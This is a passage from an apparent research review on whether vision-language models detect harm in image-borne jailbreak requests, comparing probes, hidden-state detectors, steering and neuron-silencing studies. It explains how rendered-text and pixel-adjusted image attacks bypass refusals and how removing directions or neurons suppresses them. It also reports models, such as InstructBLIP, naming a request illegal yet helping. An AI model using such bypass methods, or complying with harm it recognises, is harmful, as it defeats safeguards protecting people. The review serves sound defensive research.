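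Wei and colleagues' method differs from Zou and colleagues' in its baseline as well as its direction. Wei and colleagues compare a prompt with the same typed text and no image, while Zou and colleagues replace the image with a caption. When the harmful request is typed, removing the image leaves the harm in place, so the comparison isolates the effect of the image. When the request is image-borne, removing the image also removes the harm and leaves something like "Demonstrate how to perform this activity", so the measured shift combines the effect of the harmful content with the effect of having an image.

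Two experiments varied the picture while keeping the typed harmful request the same. In one, the researchers added noise to the generated pictures, and clearer pictures produced larger shifts and more compliance. In the other, they ranked five pictures for each request by how well they matched its text, and better matches had the same two effects. The last token's state must therefore depend on what the picture shows. This doesn't establish that the state registers harm in the picture, since a picture might have this effect because it is relevant to the request.

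### What Wei and colleagues tested on image-borne requests

Wei and colleagues report three results for requests whose typed text is harmless. One is the count of warnings in compliant answers. Another is that the jailbreak direction, although estimated from typed harm, predicted which image-borne requests the model would fulfil. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fulfilled request scores higher than a randomly chosen refused one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

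This suggests that models refuse typed and image-borne requests in a similar way, but it isn't evidence that they recognize harm in the requests they fulfil. The perception-failure account predicts that a model refuses some image-borne requests because it notices the harm, and fulfils the others because it doesn't. A direction that separates refused from fulfilled requests would also score well in that case.

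The remaining result is closer to the right comparison. Image-borne requests that the model fulfilled shifted further along the jailbreak direction than harmless prompts, whose shifts stayed near zero. So at least one measure differs between the two groups even though the model answers both. But all the harmful images contained the harmful words, and the harmless prompts came from general benchmarks with different kinds of images, so the shift could reflect a caption written into a picture rather than harm. If it does reflect harm, that harm was written in the image and not only depicted.

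Neither the paper nor its appendices include a probe trained to separate harmful from harmless image-borne requests. The extra probes on ShareGPT4V and InternVL repeat the typed-harm test. The near-perfect scores don't contradict Zou and colleagues' 65%, because the two teams gave their probes different tasks.

### How much the harmless examples matter

Another study does seem to contradict the 65%. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Zhao and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head, using MM-SafetyBench for the harmful inputs. More than half of the probes exceeded 80% accuracy, although they were trained on only a tenth of the data.

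MM-SafetyBench contains no harmless prompts, so the researchers added safe data that another team generated. They also used all 13 of the benchmark's topics, including the legal and financial advice that Zou and colleagues left out because it isn't clearly harmful. A probe that learned to detect harm should struggle on these topics, while one that learned to tell the datasets apart would do well.

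Some heads stayed above 80% when the probe had only two training examples. A probe can't learn what malware, hate speech and unlicensed financial advice have in common from one harmful and one harmless prompt, but it may learn to distinguish two styles of prompt.

Zheng and colleagues made a more informative comparison within LLaVA-1.5-7B, counting the heads that could reliably identify malicious prompts, first with typed text alone and then with images. Adding images reduced the number of these heads, and refusals fell by 24%. After safety training with images, the number rose again and refusals increased from 41.92% to 81.28%. If the probes detect only a difference between datasets, it's unclear why their success should rise and fall with refusals. The results are consistent with a harm signal that images weaken and training can strengthen, although the trained model may also separate the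 inputs better because it now refuses one group.

Text-only studies show how much the choice of data affects a probe's score. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and reached an F1 score of 99% on one benchmark but 83% and 84% on two others. The study of distilled language models found that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. None of the VLM probe studies above reports a separate error rate for the equivalent images, such as a kitchen knife or a locksmith at work.

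A better test could use the images that Li and colleagues paired with a single neutral prompt, because a probe couldn't learn anything from the typed words. Researchers would still need harmless images of the same objects in the same style, and would have to score text rendered in the images separately from harm they depict. Training the probe on some topics and testing it on others would show whether it had learned to detect harm or only to recognize particular topics.

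### Images that separate late

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show at which layer a difference appears. In *Innocence in the Crossfire*, Nandi, Joshi and Chakraborty (2025) plotted the last token's hidden state at each of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They gave the model either text alone or an image alone, using 100 toxic and 100 harmless examples of each.

Toxic and harmless texts began to separate by layer 3 and were clearly separated by layer 7. Images separated much later. Pictures of bloodshed, domestic violence, drugs, firearms and pornography were hard to tell from pictures of animals, birds and flowers until layer 21, and were clearly separated by layer 23. Hateful memes separated from the harmless pictures by layer 22.

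This suggests that the model does register toxic images, but late. As in the two-number example, a signal can be absent at layer 10 and clear at layer 23. This fits the timing problem Wang and colleagues proposed, in which the model understands the input too late to refuse it.

Nandi and colleagues didn't measure whether refusals depend on this timing, and their plots have other explanations. The toxic and harmless pictures differ in subject as much as in harm, and the memes contain words while the animal photographs presumably don't. With no typed question, the last token also probably collects few details of the picture until the model prepares to describe it. The late separation may therefore partly reflect differences between the descriptions the model is about to write.

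Adding a typed question removed the separation after the early layers. When Nandi and colleagues paired harmless questions with toxic or harmless images, the two groups were distinguishable up to layer 5, then merged for the rest of the network. With toxic questions, they merged after the first layer. The researchers conclude that models can distinguish toxic from harmless inputs when given text or images alone, but lose this ability when the two are combined.

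The early separation is odd, because the same model showed no difference between toxic and harmless images alone until after layer 20. It probably comes from something other than the images' toxicity, such as differences between the questions in the two groups. The later merging is easier to explain, because both groups contain the same type of question and only the picture differs. If the question doesn't depend on the picture, the last token doesn't need to carry information about it, so a model that fully understood the picture could produce the same plots. But the model can't answer an image-borne request without using the picture. Layer-by-layer probes on such requests could show whether the harm reaches the last token before or after a refusal would normally start.

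## Detectors built on internal signals, and what they detect

Several teams have built detectors that use a model's hidden states to flag harmful prompts before the model answers them. A working detector seems to support the recognition account. If it can identify a request as harmful from those hidden states, and the model fulfils the request anyway, the model had the information and failed to act on it.

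This argument holds only if the detector catches requests that the model fulfils, because a detector that catches refused requests may only be predicting the refusal. The detector must also respond to harm rather than to something else the harmful prompts share, such as a white background, printed words or noise. Like the probes trained on safe and unsafe labels, it may pick up on any difference between the two groups of prompts.

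### How HiddenDetect scores a prompt

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a detector that needs no training. It measures how strongly a model's hidden states point towards words associated with refusal.

To make the word list, the researchers collected answers to harmful prompts with images and kept the words most common in refusals. They then converted the last token's hidden state into word scores after every layer and added any of the five highest-scoring words that were related to refusal. They repeated this until few new words appeared. The published list has 20 entries, some of them fragments of words. It includes "sorry" and "unfortunately", but about half of the entries are words about danger or crime, such as "illegal", "deadly" and "conspiracy".

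With $H_j$ and $W$ as in Xu and colleagues' search for the "sorry" layers, let $z_j = W H_j$ be the scores for all words after layer $j$, and let $r$ be a vector with a 1 for each word on the list $R$ and a 0 for every other word. The refusal strength at layer $j$ is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$F_j = \frac{z_j \cdot r}{\lVert z_j \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert} = \frac{\sum_{w \in R} z_j(w)}{\sqrt{20}\, \lVert z_j \rVert}$$

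The right-hand side is the sum of the 20 words' scores, divided by a measure of how large the scores are overall. It can rise even when the model is very unlikely to say any of the words.

To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues calculated the difference in average refusal strength between six unsafe prompts and six safe ones at each layer. They kept the range from the first to the last layer at which this difference was larger than in the final layer. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the range was layers 16 to 29. A prompt's score is the area under its curve of $F_j$ across those layers, and the detector flags any prompt whose score exceeds a threshold.

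### Results on typed and image-borne requests

The table gives HiddenDetect's AUROC for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

| Model | XSTest, typed | FigStep requests, typed | FigStep requests, rendered | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |

Both typed tests include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Those in XSTest sound harmful, and half of the 300 harmless prompts in the typed FigStep set use the same step-by-step wording as the attack. HiddenDetect did well on both tests, so for typed text it responds to more than format.

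The image tests have no such control. Their harmless prompts come from MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about pictures, such as which fruit is to the right of the plums. None of these prompts looks like a FigStep page. This may explain why the detector did better on MM-SafetyBench, which consists mostly of prompts with images, than on either typed test, even though Jiang and colleagues found that images weaken the signal it relies on.

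One advantage of HiddenDetect over a trained classifier is that its word list is fixed, so it can't learn to treat white pages as harmful. It flags a prompt only if the scores for the listed words rise. But "illegal" could score highly just because the word is in the image. One of the six unsafe prompts that Jiang and colleagues used to choose the layers shows the words "illegal online gambling operation". After a model reads those words, its hidden states may encode "illegal" whether or not it treats the request as harmful.

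The way the researchers chose the layers is also a concern. They used six unsafe prompts, three of them in the formats of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and safe prompts in neither format. In a separate test on rendered FigStep requests, the AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502, or chance, with only the other layers. The result on rendered text therefore depends on the choice of layers.

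*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) later reported an AUROC for HiddenDetect of only 0.577 on FigStep, which is close to chance, and 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench, again with harmless prompts from a version of MM-Vet. These figures may be too low, because researchers proposing a rival detector have little reason to optimize an older one.

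### A later and weaker signal

Jiang and colleagues also plotted refusal strength at each layer for four kinds of harmful prompt. Two were direct requests, with or without a matching generated picture, and two were indirect jailbreak versions, with or without a picture. The refusal signal was strong at all layers for the direct requests. It was weaker and peaked later for the jailbreak versions, and latest for those with a picture. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later.

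They conclude that converting an image into something the language model can use delays the safety signal. But attaching a picture isn't enough to suppress the signal, which stayed strong for direct requests with a picture. The larger difference is between requests that state the harm directly and requests that leave the model to work it out.

A late signal is consistent with both accounts, because a detector that sums over layers 16 to 29 can pick up a signal that appears after the layers where refusals form. It also fits what Nandi and colleagues saw in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where harmful pictures separated late. Jiang and colleagues projected FigStep prompts and found that harmful and harmless ones were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24, but that in the final layer many harmful prompts still had lower refusal scores than harmless ones.

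*Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar readout to the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Across the layers, the signal for depicted harm followed a pattern closer to that of MM-SafetyBench-style images than to that of FigStep's rendered text. In the last third of the layers, it was slightly weaker than the signal for MM-SafetyBench-style images.

### Reading the scores for the first word

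An earlier detector used only the model's output scores. Before LLaVA writes the first word of its answer, it scores each of 32,000 possible tokens. The word it chooses is usually uninformative, such as "The" or "1", but Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, suspected that the full set of scores would be more revealing. They trained a linear classifier on those scores to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

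They took their harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, using the images that combine a generated picture with the harmful words. They first used normal questions from other benchmarks as the harmless set, but this made the task too easy. They then had GPT-4 write 1,800 harmless questions on subjects such as health, finance and daily activities, and converted them into images and prompts in MM-SafetyBench's style. HiddenDetect's image tests lack this control. They trained the classifier on 130 harmful and 90 harmless examples from these sets, plus 1,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data, and tested it on the rest.

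LLaVA-1.5-7B fulfilled 70.8% of the harmful requests in the test set. The classifier missed 7.0% of the harmful requests and had an AUROC of 0.970. It therefore caught at least 90% of the harmful requests that LLaVA fulfilled, even if LLaVA fulfilled every request the classifier missed. The reported accuracy implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless requests. Across the seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 0.98.

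Zhao and colleagues also asked LLaVA directly whether following each request could have harmful or illegal results. Its replies had an AUROC of 0.440, slightly worse than guessing. On this test, harm could be detected from the model's scores but not from its replies. The model did better on Gou and colleagues' requests, but the harmless questions in that set were easier to tell from attacks.

Classifiers trained on the scores for the second and later words of the answer did worse than those trained on the first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model "fools itself" as it writes. A simpler explanation is that the scores for later words depend heavily on the words just before them, and so carry less information about the request.

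### The same classifier on CLIP

Zhao and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on CLIP, the network that supplies LLaVA's image encoder, using its representations of the image, the typed text, and both. CLIP doesn't answer requests, so it has no refusals to trigger. This test complicates the results above, which look like good evidence that the model recognizes harm in requests it fulfils.

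| Input to the classifier | Harmful requests missed (%) | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image only | 15.84 | 76.78 | 0.857 |
| CLIP, typed text only | 6.35 | 89.82 | 0.958 |
| CLIP, image and text | 8.30 | 87.06 | 0.953 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-word scores | 7.00 | 90.09 | 0.970 |

The classifier that saw only the typed text did almost as well as the one that used LLaVA's scores. Zhao and colleagues read through the data and found that the attack prompts often contained phrases such as "without leaving a trace" and "discreetly", which were missing from the harmless ones. Hu and colleagues describe this leakage.

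By the same calculation as before, the classifier on CLIP's text representation caught at least 91% of the harmful requests that LLaVA fulfilled. Since a classifier could find this information in the prompt without LLaVA, finding it in LLaVA's output scores is weak evidence that LLaVA had recognized the harm.

The image-only result is harder to interpret. An accuracy of 76.78% is well above chance, so the encoder's output already separated many of the harmful images from the harmless ones before the base model processed them. But the harmful images were also gloomier and contained harmful words, so lighting, printed text or the depicted activity could each explain the result. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the field needs datasets on which a classifier that sees only the image, or only the text, does little better than guessing.

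They also used their classifier to steer the answer. When it flagged an attack, they made the model begin with an apology saying that the answer would be harmful, ending in "because", and let it continue. In one example, InstructBLIP identified the activity as cyber espionage, wrote that sharing the steps would be illegal and unethical, and then offered some general tips. The forced opening had already described the request as harmful, so the example isn't evidence of spontaneous recognition, but it shows that a model can state the harm and still help.

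### JailNeurons

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, tested their detector only on attacks that had succeeded, which makes their results more relevant to whether models recognize harm in requests they still fulfil. They started with prompts that had jailbroken a model. At each layer, they searched for a small set of neurons (individual units of a layer's activity) that, when suppressed, would make the model start its answer with "Sorry". These neurons, which they call JailNeurons, made up less than 2% of all neurons with their usual settings. The detector is a linear classifier trained on the activity of these neurons at several layers.

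The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B that each of three detectors caught, with false alarms limited to 5%. JailBreakV is a mixed collection of attacks, some of them in FigStep's format. JAMLLM uses images whose pixels an algorithm has adjusted to make the model comply.

| Detector | JailBreakV | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailNeurons | 99.7 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
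| First-word scores, as in Zhao and colleagues | 100.0 | 95.2 | 43.3 |
| HiddenDetect | 33.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

HiddenDetect caught between a third and just over half of these attacks, far more than the 5% expected from guessing. Some requests that the model fulfils therefore raise the scores of refusal and danger words. This is probably the best evidence for recognition from any detector, because the word list is fixed and the model complied every time. However, the harmless prompts that set the false-alarm limit came from MM-Vet, which was also a weakness of HiddenDetect's original image tests.

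The JailNeurons detector is more accurate, but its success is weaker evidence of recognition. Gan and colleagues chose the neurons for their role in getting past refusal, so activity there may indicate that a jailbreak is working without indicating that the model has recognized any harm.

Their results also suggest that the detector depends on the attack's format. They built the FigStep and JAMLLM attacks from the same collection of harmful requests, AdvBench. When trained only on FigStep attacks, the detector caught every FigStep attack but only 52.4% of the JAMLLM ones. If it were responding mainly to harm, the format should have mattered much less.

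The choice of harmless training examples mattered as well. When these came from MM-Vet, the detector rarely flagged harmless prompts from other sources. When Gan and colleagues used text-only prompts instead, it flagged 28.5% of MM-Vet's questions. They suggest it had learned "superficial cues" such as whether the prompt had an image. Even the best version flagged 17% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 39% of those in OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Both sets are text only, so the equivalent error rate for images remains unknown.

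### Detectors that have never seen a harmful prompt

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* provides the clearest evidence that detectors can succeed without detecting harm. Its detector was built from 414 ordinary MM-Vet prompts and no harmful ones. The detector measured how far a new prompt's hidden state at layer 16 of LLaVA lay from the states of those prompts, and flagged anything too far away. Its AUROC was 0.992 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.996 on FigStep.

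This detector had seen only harmless examples, so it can't have learned what harm is. It responds to anything unusual, and a page of printed text with an empty numbered list is very unusual beside MM-Vet's photographs and charts. The same method worked on representations from FLAVA, a separate general-purpose model, with an AUROC of 0.970 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.982 on FigStep. High scores on these benchmarks, with MM-Vet as the harmless set, are therefore no evidence that a VLM's hidden states contain information about harm.

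Detectors of this type do badly when the harmless prompts become more varied. JailDAM, an earlier detector that uses CLIP's representations, had a precision (the share of flagged prompts that were harmful) of 94.9% in its original test. Adding harmless prompts from other domains, including questions about medical images, lowered its precision to 56.9%.

On a more varied mix of harmful and harmless prompts, however, the same paper reports AUROCs of only about 0.6 for simple classifiers using FLAVA's representations. Detectors trained on both harmful and harmless examples, using LLaVA's own hidden states, reached up to 0.986, even though the test included a type of attack absent from their training data. LLaVA's states therefore contain information useful for detection that a general-purpose model's representations don't, and some of that information may be about harm.

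However, part of the training groups prompts by the dataset they came from, so the detectors may have learned to identify datasets. They also failed on conversations that become harmful over several turns until the researchers added five to ten examples of that kind.

### Controls that would separate harm from format

The most useful control would be a harmless request rendered exactly like a harmful one. In the bank example, one image would contain "How do I get into someone else's bank account?" and the other "How do I open a savings account at a bank?" Both would use the same font, layout and typed instruction. A detector that responds only to format would score both images alike. The studies differ in how close they came to this control.

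| Study | Harmless prompts with images | Same format as the attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | MM-Vet | No, although the typed tests had look-alikes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,800 questions in MM-SafetyBench's style | Yes, but the typed text differed |
| Gan and colleagues | MM-Vet, MM-Bench and screenshots | No |
| Gong and colleagues | 150 questions rendered as FigStep images | Yes, but they plotted hidden states and built no detector |

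Gong and colleagues' images would make a good test for HiddenDetect, which needs no labelled training set. The last-layer representations of their harmful and harmless questions overlapped when the questions were rendered as images, but HiddenDetect reads earlier layers. If it still scored the harmful questions higher, the format objection would be much weaker, at least for rendered text. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that its success against MM-Vet came from the format. The DUAL-Bench images of Ren, Nakov and Naseem would also work, since they pair harmful and harmless instructions in one layout.

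Even a matched test could mislead if the wording reveals the label, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' data. Researchers should therefore run the same classifier on CLIP's image representation and on the typed text alone, and count only what the VLM's own states add beyond those baselines. They should also report results separately for the requests that the model fulfilled, as Gan and colleagues did.

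For depicted harm, the control would again be harmless pictures of the same objects, such as a person at a laptop paying a bill with their own card. None of the detector studies used such matched scenes, and Jiang and colleagues' MM-SafetyBench figure combines depicted harm, rendered text and typed attacks. Detectors so far provide almost no evidence about whether the model recognizes harm in requests that only a picture makes harmful.

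## Experiments that change the model's internal states

A probe can find harm in a model's hidden states even if the model never uses that information. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first is above 1. Harmful text is at (2, 0), harmful images are at (0, 2), and everything harmless is at (0, 0). A probe trained on images would use the second number and classify every image correctly. The model would still fulfil every harmful request in an image, because its refusals depend only on the first number.

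Researchers test which information affects the model's answer by changing its hidden states while it runs. In the example, raising the first number makes the model refuse, while raising the second has no effect. *Compositional Unalignment* reports a real case in which directions that detected harm almost perfectly did not control refusal.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal in text

The clearest evidence that harm and refusal are separate signals comes from models that handle only text. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. (This is a different team from the one that built the first-word detector.)

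The chat format adds a few markers after the user's request. Zhao and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the request and at the last of these markers. Either state can reflect the whole request. Deleting the markers lowered Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates by about 15 and 17 points. Part of the refusal therefore seems to form only once the model has read the markers.

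They then looked at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the hidden states for answered harmful requests were closer on average to those for refused harmful requests than to those for answered harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for answered harmless requests. Refused harmless requests also switched, from being closer to answered harmless requests to being closer to refused harmful ones. Hidden states at the end of the request thus grouped mainly by harm, and those at the end of the prompt mainly by whether the model would refuse.

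From these groups, Zhao and colleagues calculated two directions at each layer, where $\mu$ is the average hidden state of a group:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\text{request end}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{request end}}_{\text{harmless}} \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{\text{prompt end}}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\text{prompt end}}_{\text{answered}}$$

In Llama-2, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests, a method called steering, could make a model refuse them. At the best layers for Llama-3, the harm direction produced refusals in 94% of cases and the refusal direction in 100%. The harm direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

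Counting refusals therefore can't show that the directions do different things. To separate them, the researchers added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This makes "No" both the answer for a harmless request and a typical way to refuse.

| Request | Steering | Answer about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
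| Harmless | Along the harm direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Along the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Against the harm direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Against the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The harm direction weakened the model's "No" to harmless requests, whereas a direction that only made refusal more likely would have strengthened it. The harm direction therefore seems to change the model's verdict, while the refusal direction mostly changes the wording of the reply.

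The harm direction could still partly represent dangerous-sounding subjects, since the harmless examples were mostly ordinary instructions. But the harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest, whose prompts sound dangerous, and the models' internal states at the end of these requests were still on the harmless side.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector that labels a request harmful if the model's hidden states at the end of the request are, on average across layers, closer to those for harmful requests than to those for harmless ones. It flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 answered, but only 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off may be poorly placed. If the figures are accurate, text-only models answer some harmful requests that they recognize as harmful and others that they don't. The detector often classed requests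 reworded to be persuasive as harmless, but it still detected harm in every Llama-2 and Llama-3 case that used a jailbreak template.

This matters for VLMs because Zou et al. and Wei et al. both read the hidden state at the last token of the whole prompt. If the text-only result carries over, that position mostly reflects the answer the model is about to give. The last word of the typed request would be a better position to read. In most VLMs it comes after the image, so its hidden state can include what the picture shows.

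### How the neuron study found its neurons

A direction in a hidden state spans thousands of numbers. To find out whether refusal depends on a much smaller part of the model, Li and colleagues searched among roughly a million neurons in each of their ten VLMs.

They narrowed the search in three steps:

1. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to separate harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered. They kept the neurons whose activity differed most between the two groups, which left 1,800 to 2,300 per model.
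2. They tested up to 500 of these one at a time by replacing the neuron's activity with its average on harmless requests. For each neuron, they measured how much this lowered the probability that the answer would open with the first token of a stock refusal phrase.
3. They silenced all the neurons they had confirmed and ran the search again, for three rounds in total. Networks can compensate when one part stops working, so some neurons show an effect only after others are gone.

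Silencing almost any neuron moves the probabilities slightly. To allow for this, Li and colleagues also replaced the activity of 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, and compared each candidate with them:

$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average drop in refusal probability over 250 harmful requests when neuron $n$ is replaced, and $\mu_{\text{control}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that drop for the controls. They confirmed a neuron only if its drop was clearly larger than the controls' after correcting for the number of tests.

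For typed requests, the search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds of the search found 76, 22 and 7 neurons, so a single round would have missed more than a quarter of them. Silencing the whole set reduced refusals by 9 to 33 points on held-out requests and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different dataset. General ability barely changed, with scores on the knowledge test MMLU moving by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

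In some models, these neurons seem to control how a refusal is worded more than whether the model refuses. On the second dataset, silencing them in Gemma-4-31B cut answers containing stock refusal phrases by 23.5 points, but refusals as judged by GPT-4o fell by only 2.0 points. The effect resembles that of the refusal direction Zhao and colleagues found in text-only models.

### The same search with pictures

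Li and colleagues repeated the search using the images they had paired with a single neutral prompt. They searched more types of neuron than they had for text but confirmed only 0 to 9 neurons per model, or 40 across the ten models.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, silencing a single neuron cut refusals by 40 points on held-out images from the collection used to find it, but had no effect on images from other sources. Li and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond to surface features of the images in that collection.

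The table shows how silencing each set of neurons changed the models' results on new requests, in percentage points. The figures for typed harm are averages over requests with no image and with seven kinds of image.

| Model | Neurons found (text / visual) | Refusal of depicted harm (%) | Change, text neurons silenced | Change, visual neurons silenced | Change for typed harm, text neurons silenced |
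|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | 62.1 | −24.5 | +6.8 | −72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | 56.3 | −26.3 | +24.0 | −87.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 3 | 89.2 | −14.5 | +7.0 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | 88.7 | −25.6 | +5.6 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | 93.4 | −32.7 | +1.5 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 / 8 | 50.8 | −9.2 | +5.3 | −40.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 / 5 | 57.8 | −13.6 | −2.1 | −43.1 |
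| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 / 9 | 55.4 | −24.3 | −6.9 | −48.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 / 0 | 89.1 | −26.4 | None found | −26.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 / 0 | 10.4 | +0.2 | None found | −65.0 |

Silencing the visual neurons had no consistent effect and sometimes raised refusals. Silencing the text neurons cut refusals of harmful pictures by about 20 points on average, even though the typed words were harmless and the researchers had found these neurons using only text.

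So when a VLM refuses a harmful picture, the refusal depends partly on the neurons it uses to refuse harmful text. In those cases, something about the picture reaches the refusal mechanism, which is recognition in the causal sense. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the perception-failure account, in which models can't tell safe from unsafe inputs once the prompt includes an image.

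The two accounts disagree about pictures whose requests the model fulfils, and the result doesn't cover those. A direct test would record the activity of the text neurons while the model processes a harmful picture and then complies. If they are no more active than for a harmless picture, the harm signal isn't reaching them. If they are more active, but not enough to trigger a refusal, the signal is reaching them too weakly.

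The near-absence of visual neurons is also weaker evidence than the counts suggest, because the confirmation step checks only the first token of the answer. If a model describes the picture before declining, this step would barely detect a neuron's contribution to the refusal, however strong. Li and colleagues also note that the zero count for GLM-4.1V is uninformative because the model refused only 5.7% of the harmful images used in the search, leaving few refusals to trace.

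### Five directions for text, at least fifty for pictures

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison using directions. They found the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs at a layer, and then removed the top $k$ of them from the hidden state:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

They increased $k$ and counted how many stock refusals disappeared. As a control, they also removed $k$ random directions. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in points. The two "net" columns subtract the effect of removing the random directions.

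| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Text, net | Pictures | Pictures, random | Pictures, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −4 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −5 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −4 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

The effect for text levels off after about five directions, while the effect for pictures grows until 50. Li and colleagues base their conclusion about the number of directions on this contrast.

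The random control undermines this conclusion. Removing 50 random directions cut refusals of pictures by 25 points, so nearly half of the 53-point effect has nothing to do with harm. Li and colleagues point out that the net effect, after subtracting the random control, still grows from 22 points with five directions removed to 28 with 50. But it was already 25 points with one, so a single direction seems to account for most of the reduction in refusals of pictures that is specific to this method.

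Removing five directions lowered the model's refusal rate on text requests by only about five points, whereas silencing 105 neurons in the same model lowered it by 21 points on held-out requests. The two tests counted refusals differently, so the comparison is rough. The effect of removing directions levels off at five, but these directions account for only a small part of the model's refusals of text.

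Three other models, all versions of Qwen3-VL, showed the same pattern. Going from five directions to 50 increased the effect by 9 to 35 points for pictures and by 2 to 5 points for text. Only Qwen2.5-VL had a random control, so some of that increase may have come from general disruption.

Even if visual safety is diffuse, meaning spread over many directions, that wouldn't favour either account. On the recognition account, the model could represent the harm in a picture across 50 directions without connecting them to refusal. On the perception-failure account, the safety-relevant layers can't use a spread-out signal because they learned to respond to a compact one. Li and colleagues say that "diffuse" does not mean "absent".

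The images make the result harder to interpret. About 86% of the harmful ones are real photographs, and they cover 21 categories of harm. Photographs vary so much that almost any distinction between two sets of them might need more directions than the same distinction between two sets of sentences. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the complexity of visual safety from the complexity of images in general. One way to check would be to count the directions needed for a harmless distinction, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes, in both photographs and captions.

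The mix of images also means the finding applies mainly to depicted harm. Results may be quite different for rendered requests, which several of these models refused almost as often as typed ones.

### Three corrections to the hidden state

Silencing neurons and removing directions show what a refusal depends on when it happens. Other researchers have tried to restore refusals that an image has suppressed. Three of their methods change the last token's hidden state while the model runs, without retraining, but they are based on different explanations of why the image suppresses refusal.

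| Method | What it compares the prompt with | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CMRM | The typed text alone and the typed text with a blank image | The whole difference that the blank image makes |
| ShiftDC | The same prompt with a caption instead of the image | The part of the difference that lies along the direction from unsafe to safe text |
| JRS-Rem | The typed text without the image | The part of the difference that lies along the direction from refused to fulfilled requests, if that part is large enough |

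*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* introduces CMRM and treats the problem as a general shift that any image causes. Zou and colleagues, who developed ShiftDC, assume that the image makes a harmful request look safe. Wei and colleagues, who developed JRS-Rem, assume that the model recognizes the harm but has moved into a state where it complies.

The arithmetic shows how similar ShiftDC and JRS-Rem are. If $h_{\text{image}}$ and $h_{\text{caption}}$ are the hidden states for the two versions of a prompt and $s$ is the direction from unsafe to safe text, ShiftDC calculates

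$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{image}} - \frac{(h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{caption}}) \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $s$ gives $\hat{h} \cdot s = h_{\text{caption}} \cdot s$. At that layer, the corrected state therefore has the same position along the safety direction as the captioned prompt, and keeps everything else from the image. ShiftDC is in effect a more selective version of ECSO, which replaces the image with a caption. It can restore a refusal only if the caption conveys the harm, so the VLM must be able to describe that harm.

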